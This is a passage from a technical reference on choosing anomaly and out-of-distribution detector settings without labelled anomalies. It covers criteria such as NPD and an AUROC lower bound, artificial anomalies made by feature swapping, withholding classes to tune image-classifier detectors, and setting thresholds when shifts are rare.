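Dai and Fan searched for settings with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a Bayesian optimisation method. It uses the criterion to divide the settings tried so far into a good group and the rest. It then estimates the density of each group across the range of possible settings, and next tries a setting where the good group is dense compared with the rest. They ran 500 trials for each detector and dataset.

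The datasets had 5 to 1,555 features and fewer than 50,000 points each. Each of five random splits used half of the normal points to train the detectors and the other half, together with the anomalies, to test them.

These are the mean AUROCs:

| How the settings were chosen | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | DPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting, found with test labels | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
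| NPD | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.744 | 0.804 |
| EAG | 0.772 | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| RTM | 0.765 | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.740 |
| Excess mass or mass-volume | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.726 |
| Defaults | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| Random choice | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.745 | 0.712 |

(Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point. DPAD trains one to pack normal data densely, and scores inputs by their nearest neighbours.)

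For the one-class SVM and DPAD, NPD comes close to the best setting and clearly beats every alternative. It helps only slightly for the autoencoder, since even a random choice is within 0.03 of the best. For Deep SVDD, it does no better than a random choice, although a better setting would add almost 0.06. On wilt, where Goix got misleading results from volume, NPD gave the one-class SVM an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.486 for the volume criteria and 0.334 for RTM.

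Dai and Fan also used the criteria to choose from a pool of 2,667 candidates built from all four algorithms. NPD's choices had a mean AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.781 for an isolation forest with default settings and 0.752 for a random choice. The consensus methods ModelCentrality and HITS did worse than random, at 0.707 and 0.734. More than half the candidates are one-class SVMs, so the consensus methods may again have favoured a large group of similar candidates over better ones.

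NPD is less reliable on other neural detectors. Dai and Fan tried five more on 14 small datasets, and NPD gave the best settings for two of them. For the other three, at least one simpler criterion did better, and for two of these, NPD's choices had mean AUROCs of only 0.47 and 0.27. NPD cannot detect when scores rank anomalies as more normal than normal data, but this only partly explains the low AUROCs, because even the best setting for the detector with the 0.27 mean averaged only 0.49.

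### A lower bound on the AUROC

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, reach almost the same criterion from the definition of the AUROC. Let Δ be the score of a random anomaly minus the score of a random normal input. The AUROC is the probability that Δ is positive. If Δ has a positive mean μ and a variance V, Cantelli's inequality states that

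P(Δ ≤ 0) ≤ V / (V + μ²)

The two scores are independent once the reference set is fixed, so V is the sum of their variances. It follows that

AUROC ≥ 1/B, where B = 1 + (variance of normal scores + variance of anomaly scores) / (difference in means)²

Suppose normal scores have mean 1 and variance 0.04, and anomaly scores have mean 2 and variance 0.16. Then B = 1 + 0.20/1 = 1.2, and the AUROC is at least 0.83. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(1/√0.20) ≈ 0.99, so the bound can be loose. But the bound also covers non-Gaussian scores. For example, if the difference between an anomaly score and a normal score is just below zero one time in six and about 1.2 otherwise, it has the same mean and variance but is positive only 83% of the time.

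The bound equals 2 × NPD / (1 + 2 × NPD). In this example, NPD is 2.5, so the formula again gives 0.83. The two criteria therefore rank detectors identically on the same scores, as long as the anomalies have the higher mean. If they don't, Wilkinghoff and Tan set the bound to zero, which removes NPD's problem with direction.

1/B is a lower bound on the AUROC when the anomalies are real. If artificial anomalies replace them, the bound holds only for the AUROC against the artificial ones, and the AUROC against a real shift can fall below 1/B.

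### Swapping features between recordings

Wilkinghoff and Tan tested the bound on machine sounds such as those in the DCASE challenge, an annual machine-listening competition. Each task provides 1,000 recordings of normal operation, 990 made under one set of conditions and 10 under another. Half the test recordings come from each set of conditions, so a detector has to catch faults without flagging the change in conditions. The benchmarks from 2022 to 2025 contain 174 tasks.

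Each of the 208 candidates combines one of four pretrained audio networks with one of 52 pooling methods, which turn the network's outputs over time into a single vector. A candidate scores a recording by the logarithm of its distance to the nearest reference recording. A variant called local density normalisation divides this distance by the typical distance between neighbours in that region, so that sparse regions of normal data don't cause false alarms.

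Wilkinghoff and Tan make artificial anomalies without any labels by mixing features from different recordings. They fill in each feature of a new vector with its value from a normal recording, chosen at random for each feature. For example, they could make (2, 5, 8) from the vectors (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 7) and (3, 4, 8). They do this to the networks' outputs before pooling, so they don't have to generate artificial audio.

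Every value in a vector made by feature swapping is normal on its own, and only the combination is unusual. Feature swapping therefore relies on the same assumption as NPD's noise. For the boiler's two sensors, it would produce the same distribution as that noise and would also favour detector C.

### Optimising weights instead of choosing one detector

In a second paper, Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds*, use the bound to combine all 208 candidates. The combined score is a weighted sum, with the weight of candidate m given by

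wₘ = exp(aₘ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

so the weights are positive and add up to 1. All the a's start at zero, which gives equal weights. Gradient descent then adjusts them over 100 steps to make B as small as possible. This works because B depends only on means and variances, which change smoothly with the weights. The AUROC changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it directly.

The challenge's own measure is the harmonic mean of three quantities: the AUROC under each set of conditions and a partial AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates. These are the averages over the eight development and evaluation sets, using density normalisation and a further correction that reduces the variance of the scores:

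| Method | Challenge measure |
|---|---|
| One system chosen at random | 61.62% |
| Equal weights | 64.09% |
| One system chosen with labelled anomalies | 64.22% |
| Optimised weights, feature-swapped anomalies | 64.89% |
| Oracle, which chooses systems using the true labels | 68.76% |

The optimised weights beat equal weights by 0.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.16. Equal weights already beat a random system by 2.47 points, so about three quarters of the total improvement comes from averaging and a quarter from the bound. The optimised weights also beat the system chosen with labels, by 0.67 points across all eight sets and by 1.4 points on the four evaluation sets, whose labels were not used to choose that system.

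With plain nearest-neighbour distances, the method reached 61.05%, compared with 61.74% for the system chosen with labelled anomalies and 61.39% for selection by AUROC on artificial anomalies that require metadata. Neither difference is statistically clear. Wilkinghoff and Tan suggest that the bound works better after density normalisation because this makes distances from different regions more comparable.

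The method also learns a multiplier α for the artificial scores, after a transformation that makes all scores positive. This multiplier has no best value, because B always falls as α grows. In the earlier example, B falls from 1.2 towards 1.04 without any change in the detectors, and the variance of the normal scores matters less and less. The result therefore depends partly on when the optimisation stops. The multiplier raised the main result from 64.56% to 64.89% but slightly lowered the result with Gaussian noise.

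### Choosing how to alter images

Self-supervised image detectors already train on artificial anomalies made by altering normal images, so the user has to choose how strongly to alter them. Yoo and colleagues choose the patch size for alterations such as CutOut by comparing where normal, altered and unlabelled test images fall in the network's feature space. Their criterion, DSV, is based on the idea that the altered images should fall in the same region as the test anomalies.

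DSV combines two measures. Let D be the average distance between normal and altered images. Discordance is the average distance from the test images to the normal and altered images together, divided by D. It is low when the test anomalies lie on a line between normal and altered images. Separability is the standard deviation of the test images' positions along that line, divided by D. It is high when the anomalies lie far along the line, near the altered images. The criterion to minimise is

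discordance − min(separability, ½) / discordance

(The formula in the paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, but only a minimum fits the explanation that separability stops helping once it reaches ½.)

On the carpet images, the criterion was 0.027 for a patch covering 0.128% of the image, the size that gave the highest AUROC, 0.815. It was above 0.5 for patches of 0.004% and 4%, whose AUROCs were 0.344 and 0.437. Over all 21 tasks, DSV's choices had an average AUROC of 0.813 with CutOut, compared with 0.739 for the average patch size. With CutPaste, which copies a patch to another part of the image, they averaged 0.884, compared with 0.862 for ModelCentrality. But with patches filled with their average colour, varying the patch size at random during training and testing gave 0.817, slightly better than DSV's 0.806.

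DSV needs many anomalies in the unlabelled test set, so it would give little guidance to a factory with few flawed parts. Under Yoo and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, separability is proportional to √(γ(1 − γ)), where γ is the share of anomalies. This factor is 0.5 when half the images are anomalies and 0.1 when 1% are. The effect of the anomalies on discordance is proportional to γ, so it shrinks fifty-fold between the same two cases.

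### Squaring the scores

If all scores are positive, squaring them preserves their order and therefore the AUROC, but it changes RTM, EAG, NPD and the bound.

Suppose a detector's median score is 1 and the top 5% of its scores average 3, so RTM is 2. Squaring the scores leaves the median at 1 but raises the top 5% average to at least 9, so RTM becomes at least 8. An engineer who compares a distance with a squared distance would see a large improvement in RTM even though the detector is no better.

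An increasing transformation of the scores can lower or raise the bound. In the earlier example with Gaussian scores, squaring lowers it from 0.83 to 0.78. A steep increasing function that pushes scores below about 1.33 towards 0 and scores above it towards 1 raises the bound to about 0.90. The AUROC remains 0.987 in all cases. A second detector whose Gaussian scores have the same means but variances that add up to 0.25 has a bound of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.977. The bound ranks this second detector below the first on the original scores, but above the first if the first detector's scores are squared.

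NPD's invariance to shifting and multiplying scores doesn't cover squaring them. How much this matters depends on the candidates. Wilkinghoff and Tan use log distances for all 208 of theirs, which makes the comparison fairer. Dai and Fan's pool mixes kernel scores, distances and reconstruction errors, but NPD still did well on it. When Wilkinghoff and Tan used the bound to choose between plain and density-normalised scores, they chose the better one in 66.2% of cases on the evaluation sets, whereas always choosing density normalisation would have been right in 72.1%.

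An engineer can avoid the problem by measuring the AUROC against the artificial anomalies directly. But if the anomalies are easy, many detectors reach an AUROC of exactly 1, so it can't rank them. The bound still can, because it also depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores.

### When artificial anomalies predict real ones

The most direct evidence comes from Wilkinghoff and Tan's selection experiments, which compare several kinds of artificial anomaly on the same 174 tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the bound and the true AUROC, and the regret, which is how many percentage points the chosen candidate's AUROC falls below the best candidate's. A random choice has a regret of 7.93 points.

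| Artificial anomalies | Rank correlation of the bound | Regret, choosing by bound | Regret, choosing by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 5.36 | 7.89 |
| AutoUAD's fitted Gaussian noise | 0.24 | 5.67 | 6.29 |
| Moments of sound exchanged between recordings | 0.04 | 8.30 | 8.33 |
| Feature swaps | 0.31 | 4.97 | 5.54 |
| Recordings under other conditions (domain) | 0.22 | 5.76 | 6.69 |
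| Recordings of other machine types | 0.28 | 4.98 | 5.31 |
| Recordings in other operating states | 0.36 | 4.41 | 4.80 |
| Mixture of feature swaps and other recordings | 0.31 | 4.33 | 4.28 |

Standard Gaussian noise is too easy to detect. At least 96% of the AUROCs against it were exactly 1, so choosing by AUROC was practically random. The carpet images show the same problem. With patches covering 4% of the image, the altered images were far from everything else, yet the detector did worse than chance on real flaws.

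Exchanging moments of sound has the opposite problem, because it produces artificial anomalies that are too similar to normal recordings. After density normalisation, they scored no higher on average than normal recordings in about a quarter of cases. Using them to choose hyperparameters was worse than choosing at random.

Artificial anomalies also have to differ from normal data in a way the detector is meant to detect. Recordings from other conditions worked fairly well as anomalies with plain distances, giving a regret of 4.42 on the evaluation sets, but the regret rose to 7.02 with density normalisation. This normalisation is meant to make the detector insensitive to changes of conditions, so a detector that achieved this scored poorly on these anomalies.

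The best results used real recordings from other operating states, or a mixture that included them, but both require metadata. Feature swaps need no metadata and did almost as well. Combined with density normalisation, they had a regret of 3.67 on the evaluation sets, compared with 4.76 for a system chosen with labelled anomalies from the development sets. But the rank correlations are modest, and on average feature swaps closed only 37% of the gap between a random choice and the best candidate.

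AutoUAD's noise did no better than choosing the candidate whose scores on normal data varied least, a method that had a regret of 5.53 and needs no artificial anomalies. AutoUAD's success on tabular data therefore did not carry over to sound. The comparison with feature swaps is not entirely like for like, because AutoUAD adds its noise after pooling and its detector uses only 70% of the reference recordings.

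Combining detectors reduces the damage from poor artificial anomalies. In the second paper, using anomalies made by exchanging moments of sound to select a single system gave a score of 61.02%, worse than choosing a system at random. Combining the systems with weights optimised on the same anomalies gave 64.17%, but equal weights gave 64.09%, so the protection came from averaging, not from the anomalies. Optimising the weights on recordings of other machine types, which were useful for selecting a single system, lowered the result to 63.10%.

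The kind of artificial anomaly is itself a hyperparameter, and so far researchers have chosen it using labels. Wilkinghoff and Tan recommended feature swaps after comparing results on the DCASE benchmarks from 2022 to 2025, and their second paper reports its gains on the same benchmarks. A test on data other than machine sounds, with the kind of anomaly fixed beforehand, would show whether the recommendation holds there.

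## Tuning image-classifier detectors by withholding classes

If the reference data have class labels, an engineer can simulate a shift without inventing anomalies by removing a few classes, retraining the classifier on the rest, and treating images of the removed classes as the shift. Mondal and colleagues use this idea to tune detectors attached to image classifiers. They assume that settings that detect the withheld classes will also detect unfamiliar images that arrive later.

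### How much the tuning set matters

Researchers usually tune these detectors on a separate image collection, and the widely used OpenOOD benchmark supplies one for each classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced these tuning sets in *OpenOOD v1.5* because earlier papers had chosen settings on the test images. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the set has 1,000 images from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For ImageNet classifiers, it has 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. The tuning and test sets share no out-of-distribution classes, but the test data include other images from the same two collections. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the OpenOOD sets to tune all the detectors it compares.

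When Mondal and colleagues tuned the same detectors on different OOD collections, the FPR95 varied enough to change the detectors' ranking on both DenseNet-101 and ResNet-18. The choice of tuning images alone can therefore make one detector look better than another in a paper.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector's performance depends on having been fitted to the same OOD collection it is tested on. They fitted detectors on half the images of one collection and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other collections. With a linear score on the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers, the mean AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. The usual precaution of testing on unseen images doesn't reveal this dependence, because the 0.945 was also measured on unseen images.

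Their explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the displacement from the mean of the normal data to the mean of the OOD data, measured in standard deviations. A linear score fitted on that shift separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖. If the score comes from other shifts whose average displacement makes an angle θ with Δ, the separation is only ‖Δ‖cos θ, so the loss is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ)

Detector B in the earlier example is a linear score fitted on a shift of 3 to the right. If the real shift has the same length but points 60° away from that direction, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.856. At 180°, the AUROC is 0.017, the same as when the pressure fell instead of rising.

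Tuning is less likely to go wrong when a detector has only one setting. Lee and Kang also tuned one constant on the OpenOOD tuning collection and found practically the same AUROC as when they tuned it on the other collections. The detector's inputs also matter. On ImageNet, a 13-parameter detector fitted on 13 statistics that ignore which class an image resembles lost 0.019 of AUROC when the collection changed, while one fitted on 13 random directions in the feature space lost 0.109.

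An older recommendation is to test on a dataset that was not used for tuning. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a three-dataset evaluation because the outliers used in training may differ from those in the application. This makes the evaluation fairer, but engineers still need data for tuning.

### The five detectors

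Mondal and colleagues tested five detectors that can be applied to an already trained classifier. Four change the activations in the last layer before the class outputs, then compute an energy score from the resulting outputs. For outputs L₁, L₂, …, the score is −log Σ exp(Lᵢ), which is high when no output is large.

- ReAct clips every activation at a ceiling τ, because unfamiliar images often produce unusually large activations. Its one setting is τ.
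- ASH keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its one setting is the percentile that decides how many to keep. The version tested here also replaces the kept values with a single constant.
- KNN is the nearest-neighbour detector, applied to features scaled to length 1. Its one setting is k, from 1 to 500.
- VRA has three settings. It sets activations below α to zero, adds γ to those between α and β, and replaces those above β with β.
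- PLF replaces each activation using a function made of three straight-line segments. Its seven settings determine where the segments meet, how steep they are and how high they lie.

For example, ReAct with a ceiling of 5 changes the activations 1, 2 and 9 to 1, 2 and 5. VRA with α = 1.5, β = 5 and γ = 0.5 changes the same activations to 0, 2.5 and 5.

### The withholding algorithm

The method has seven steps:

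1. Choose a number M of classes to withhold, and pick that many at random.
2. Train a new classifier, with the original architecture, on the remaining classes.
3. Draw several balanced tuning sets, each with images from the remaining classes as normal data and images from the withheld classes as OOD data.
4. Repeat the first three steps with other random choices of M classes.
5. Search for the detector settings with the highest AUROC, averaged over all the classifiers and tuning sets for that M.
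6. Repeat the process for other values of M. Score each value's best settings on newly drawn images, and keep the M whose settings score highest.
7. Use those settings with the original classifier, which has learned all the classes.

The search in step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation. Averaging over random choices of classes stops the settings from depending on one unusual group.

Mondal and colleagues withheld one to five of CIFAR-10's classes, choosing them at random ten times for each number, and so trained 50 classifiers. For CIFAR-100, they withheld 5 to 40 classes and trained 80 classifiers. For ImageNet, they withheld 50 to 300 of the thousand classes and trained 30 classifiers for each architecture. They report that each experiment took about half an hour, but warn that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models and for segmentation, which labels every pixel.

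### Noise and perturbed images

The study compares withholding with two cheaper ways of making OOD images, neither of which requires retraining.

The first is pure Gaussian noise. Each pixel value comes from a Gaussian with mean 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, clipped to the range 0 to 255. ReAct and VRA were originally tuned on such images for ImageNet.

The second baseline changes normal images slightly so that the classifier makes larger errors. The fast gradient sign method computes

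x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The study tried ε = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. A perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so this baseline assumes that real shifts affect the network's activations in a similar way.

*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) and *Igeood* (2022) both used adversarial perturbation to tune detectors before Mondal and colleagues described it as new to OOD detection. The 2020 paper scored CIFAR-100 images using each channel of the network separately. The channels that separated perturbed images well also tended to separate real OOD images well, which is some evidence for the assumption.

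### Results by detector

The table shows the AUROC for two of the study's five benchmarks, averaged over each benchmark's OOD test sets. CIFAR-100 has six test sets and uses a ResNet-18 classifier, while ImageNet has five and uses a ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: perturbed | CIFAR-100: withheld | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: perturbed | ImageNet: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
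| ReAct | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| ASH | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| KNN | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| VRA | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
| PLF | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.864 |

Withholding classes helped most with VRA and PLF, the detectors with the most settings. It gave both the highest average on all five benchmarks, although VRA's lead with MobileNet-V2 was negligible. The largest gains were over tuning on noise, on the CIFAR data. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, PLF detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.518 when tuned on noise and 0.787 when tuned by withholding classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that flexible detectors overfit to the artificial images.

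Withholding classes had a smaller advantage over tuning on perturbed images. On CIFAR-100 the advantage was 0.009 for PLF and 0.016 for VRA. The largest on any benchmark was 0.067, for PLF on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With ASH, perturbed images gave a higher average than withholding on four of the five benchmarks, so an engineer who uses ASH would have little reason to retrain dozens of classifiers to withhold classes.

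KNN's results on CIFAR barely depended on the tuning method. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, tuning on noise gave a poor k, but tuning on perturbed images worked as well as withholding classes.

In the paper's table, withholding classes was best for PLF on three of the five ImageNet test sets with ResNet-50, although the text reports that it was best on all five. Noise gave a much higher AUROC on textures (0.954 against 0.903) and a slightly higher one on OpenImage-O. The ImageNet results with ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 are reported without a measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether differences of about 0.01 would hold in another run.

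The choice of detector often mattered more than the tuning method. On CIFAR-10, KNN averaged at least 0.919 with all three tuning methods, and no other detector averaged above 0.899 with any of them. The simulated scores could in principle help choose between detectors too, but the study doesn't test this.

### Withheld classes and real OOD images

OpenOOD divides its test sets into near and far shifts. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near shifts change only what an image shows, while far shifts also change its style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, TinyImageNet is near and handwritten digits are far. The later version groups the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they are for detectors and counts the harder ones as near.

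Withheld classes fit the original definition of a near shift. They come from the same collection as the normal images, so they share their sources, image quality and processing. Mondal and colleagues expect settings that detect these difficult cases to detect easier ones too.

Tuning by withholding classes gave worse results on far shifts than tuning on OpenOOD's real out-of-distribution images. This held for all five detectors, both on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and on the 200-class subset. For PLF on ImageNet, the far-shift AUROC was 0.919 with withholding and 0.953 with the real images. On near shifts, withholding was at least slightly better in eight of the ten comparisons, including PLF on ImageNet, where it reached an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.768.

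Part of this pattern may come from the tuning images used by the alternative to withholding. For ImageNet, these images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far test sets. For CIFAR, they come from TinyImageNet, which is a near test set. On CIFAR's far shifts, withholding did better in four of ten cases and worse in six.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because noise is unrelated to OpenImage-O. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ReAct, VRA and PLF all detected textures better when tuned on noise than when tuned by withholding classes. For these detectors, settings that suit a difficult near shift can be worse for an easier far one.

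Withholding classes also gives no guidance about changes in how images are made. For example, the medical classifier at the start of this reference may receive scans from a new hospital. Withholding a disease tests whether the detector flags unfamiliar diseases, but the withheld and remaining scans come from the same machines. If the records identify which scanner made each image, the engineer could withhold a scanner instead. The engineer also has to decide whether a familiar disease on a new scanner should raise an alarm. OpenOOD counts a blurred picture of a dog as normal for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. Withheld classes alone provide no examples that would settle this question.

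The method can't help a factory that has only one class of non-defective parts and no further labels. When data has groups, they don't have to be types of object. For example, one could withhold topics from a text collection in the same way.

### Choosing M and the noise level

Step 6 chooses M by comparing AUROCs from different tasks. If withholding 10 classes produces an easier task than withholding 40, settings tuned with 10 withheld may get a higher AUROC without being better.

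Suppose settings tuned with 10 classes withheld have an AUROC of 0.85 on their own task, and settings tuned with 40 withheld have 0.80 on theirs. The rule chooses the first. But the second might reach 0.84 on the task with 10 withheld, while the first reaches only 0.76 on the task with 40 withheld. The second would then average 0.82 across the two tasks, against 0.805 for the first. Scoring every candidate on the same set of tasks would avoid this problem without further training, since the classifiers already exist.

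On the 200-class subset, the rule sometimes chose badly. For ASH, KNN and PLF, the chosen M had the lowest average test AUROC of the four values tried, or tied for the lowest, though each was only about 0.009 below the best. For VRA, the rule chose the best value. Mondal and colleagues don't report the simulated scores, so readers can't tell whether easier tasks caused the poor choices.

Drawing new images in step 6 doesn't fully test the settings either, because the images come from the same withheld classes and the same classifiers. Lee and Kang's objection to testing on fresh images from a familiar OOD collection applies here too. Choosing settings with some groups of withheld classes and scoring them on other groups would be a stricter test.

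The study chooses the noise level and perturbation size by the same rule, which could favour images that are trivially easy to detect. Wilkinghoff and Tan found that nearly all their detectors separated Gaussian noise from machine sounds perfectly, so noise could not be used to rank them. If the same happens with images, many values of k would have an AUROC close to 1, and the search could not distinguish good values from bad ones. That would explain KNN's poor result with noise on ResNet-50, though the study doesn't test this.

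### Carrying settings to the full classifier

The method tunes settings on classifiers trained on fewer classes than the one in use, so a setting that depends on the scale of a network's activations may not carry over. For example, if activations in the full classifier are twice as large, the same ReAct ceiling clips far more of them. VRA and PLF partly avoid this by placing their breakpoints at quantiles of the normal activations, but other settings, such as γ, are still fixed amounts.

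Lee and Kang show how large the effect can be, using a score that subtracts α times one quantity from another. Two ResNet-50 networks trained differently needed α values of 0.076 and 0.007, a tenfold difference. Classifiers retrained by the same procedure should differ less, but the risk grows as M rises and the classifiers become less alike. Lee and Kang recommend dividing such a constant by the typical scale of the quantities it combines. They rescaled the published value for one network and used it on 11 ImageNet networks, where it improved on α = 0 every time.

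### Other methods that withhold classes

Withholding classes predates this study and comes from open-set recognition, the task of classifying familiar inputs while rejecting unfamiliar ones. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) withheld every image of some classes from training to evaluate a classifier. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommended withholding classes to choose the threshold for rejecting an input.

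Others withheld half the classes. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) chose settings by balancing performance with and without the withheld classes present, so that a method could not do well by rejecting too many familiar inputs. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) tuned a system that identifies which camera took a photograph, then retrained it on all the known cameras using the chosen settings. Step 7 transfers settings in the same way. Mondal and colleagues add the average over many random choices of classes, the search over M, and a test on recent detectors for deep networks.

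*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) uses withheld classes to train a detector instead of tuning one. It divides the classes into five groups and trains five classifiers, each with a different group withheld. Each classifier learns to spread its predicted probabilities more evenly for images from its withheld group than for images from the other four. Averaging the classifiers' outputs separates normal images from OOD ones because a normal image is unfamiliar to only one classifier, while an OOD image should be unfamiliar to all five.

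The detector built by Vyas and colleagues learned from withheld classes, but they chose its hyperparameters using real OOD images from iSUN, a separate collection of scene photographs. Two of their test sets also consisted of scenes.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids retraining. It makes artificial OOD data from normal data and uses it to choose the detector's one setting, a number of classes. It reports that this leads to nearly the same choice as using real OOD data. Simply using 20% of the classes also worked well, so the setting may not be hard to choose.

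Only Lee and Kang have independently tested the method by Mondal and colleagues so far. In a brief test, they used it to choose α on CIFAR-100. They report that the tuned detector did worse than their own score, which has no setting to tune, and that the chosen α varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes were withheld.

The first problem is less serious than it sounds, because tuning α on real TinyImageNet images also scored just below leaving it untuned (0.807 against 0.808). The second suggests that a few random choices of classes may not be enough to determine even one setting. The second problem need not reduce accuracy much, since choosing α separately for each test collection, using images from that collection, raised the average AUROC to only 0.823. Lee and Kang did not test VRA or PLF, the two detectors for which withholding classes had the clearest advantage.

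## Setting the threshold when shifts are rare

Mondal and colleagues tuned their detectors on balanced sets, in which half the images were OOD. In a deployed system, shifted inputs can be thousands of times rarer than normal ones, so nearly all alarms may be false even with settings that perform very well on a balanced set.

Suppose a million inputs arrive each day and 100 of them are shifted. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises 95 true alarms a day and about 50,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 527 is genuine. A second detector, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raises 60 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one in 18 is genuine. A team that can check 1,000 alarms a day could check nearly all of the second detector's alarms. If it checked 1,000 of the first detector's alarms at random, it would find about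 two shifted inputs.

Both pairs of rates could come from one detector with two thresholds. If scores follow N(0,1) for normal inputs and N(3.29,1) for shifted inputs, a threshold of 1.645 gives the first pair. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 58%, close to the second. In that case the engineer only has to raise the threshold. The choice is harder when the setting with the better AUROC does badly at every threshold the team can accept.

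### Measures for low false-alarm rates

Detectors E and F are two settings of one algorithm, and in both, scores for normal inputs follow N(0,1). Detector E's scores for shifted inputs follow N(2.47,0.25), so they are moderately high and tightly grouped. Detector F scores 60% of the shifted inputs above every normal input but cannot distinguish the other 40% from normal ones.

| | Detector E | Detector F |
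|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.986 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 5% false positives | 95% | 62% |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | 11% | 60% |
| Partial AUROC up to 0.1% false positives | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Precision with 1,000 alarms a day | 1% | 6% |

AUROC favours E because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and only a thousandth of that range lies below 0.1%. The partial AUROC averages over the affordable part alone. If D(u) is the detection rate at false-positive rate u, the partial AUROC up to f is

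(1/f) ∫₀ᶠ D(u) du

A detector that scores at random gets f/2. (Some papers rescale this number, so values from different papers may not be comparable.)

Precision at a fixed alarm budget is the share of the b highest-scoring inputs that are actually shifted, where b is the number people can check. It depends on how rare shifts are, so an engineer who measures it on a balanced set has to correct for their rarity in the stream. If a share π of the stream is shifted, the precision at false-positive rate u is πD(u)/(πD(u) + (1 − π)u), where D(u) is the share of shifted inputs detected at that rate.

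Detectors with equal AUROCs can also perform differently at low false-positive rates. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) built two artificial problems from known distributions, so they could compute the best possible detector for each. Both ideal detectors have an AUROC of 99%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first misses 7.4% of the faults and the second misses 15%. About 99% of the first detector's alarms would be genuine on the test inputs, half of which are faulty, but less than 1% would be genuine in the stream of a million inputs.

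These measures are noisy. Wheat and colleagues found that validation miss rate predicted test miss rate much less reliably than validation AUROC predicted test AUROC. An engineer may therefore get better results by averaging over the widest range of false-positive rates the application can tolerate than by comparing settings at a single rate.

Both measures need examples of the shift, so without labels the engineer has to compute them on artificial anomalies or withheld classes. Among the criteria that use no anomalies, Goix's area under the mass-volume curve covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Normalized pseudo discrepancy uses the means and variances of all the scores, so it doesn't give extra weight to low false-positive rates.

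### What normal data can fix

Normal data are enough to control the false-positive rate, but a low rate takes a lot of them. With 10,000 held-out normal scores, the 99.9th percentile depends on the ten highest. A count of about ten typically varies by about √10, or a third, so the realised false-positive rate is typically off by a third too. For 95% of held-out sets of this size, the rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171%. At a million inputs a day, that means 480 to 1,710 false alarms instead of 1,000. This error doesn't average out over time, because the same threshold applies every day. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the target rate would take 100,000 scores.

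Conformal p-values give the percentile method an exact guarantee. With n held-out normal scores, the p-value of a new input with score s is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p ≤ α. If 4 of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.005. When the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the probability of an alarm is at most α. Without ties, it is also at least α − 1/(n + 1). This holds for any detector fitted on separate data, provided that later normal inputs follow the same distribution as the held-out ones.

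The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 999 held-out scores can never raise an alarm at α = 0.1%. The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out samples an engineer might have drawn, so the false-positive rate from any one sample still has the error of a third. To be 95% sure that this rate stays below 0.1%, the engineer has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 10,000 scores instead of the tenth-highest, which halves the average false-positive rate and lowers the detection rate.

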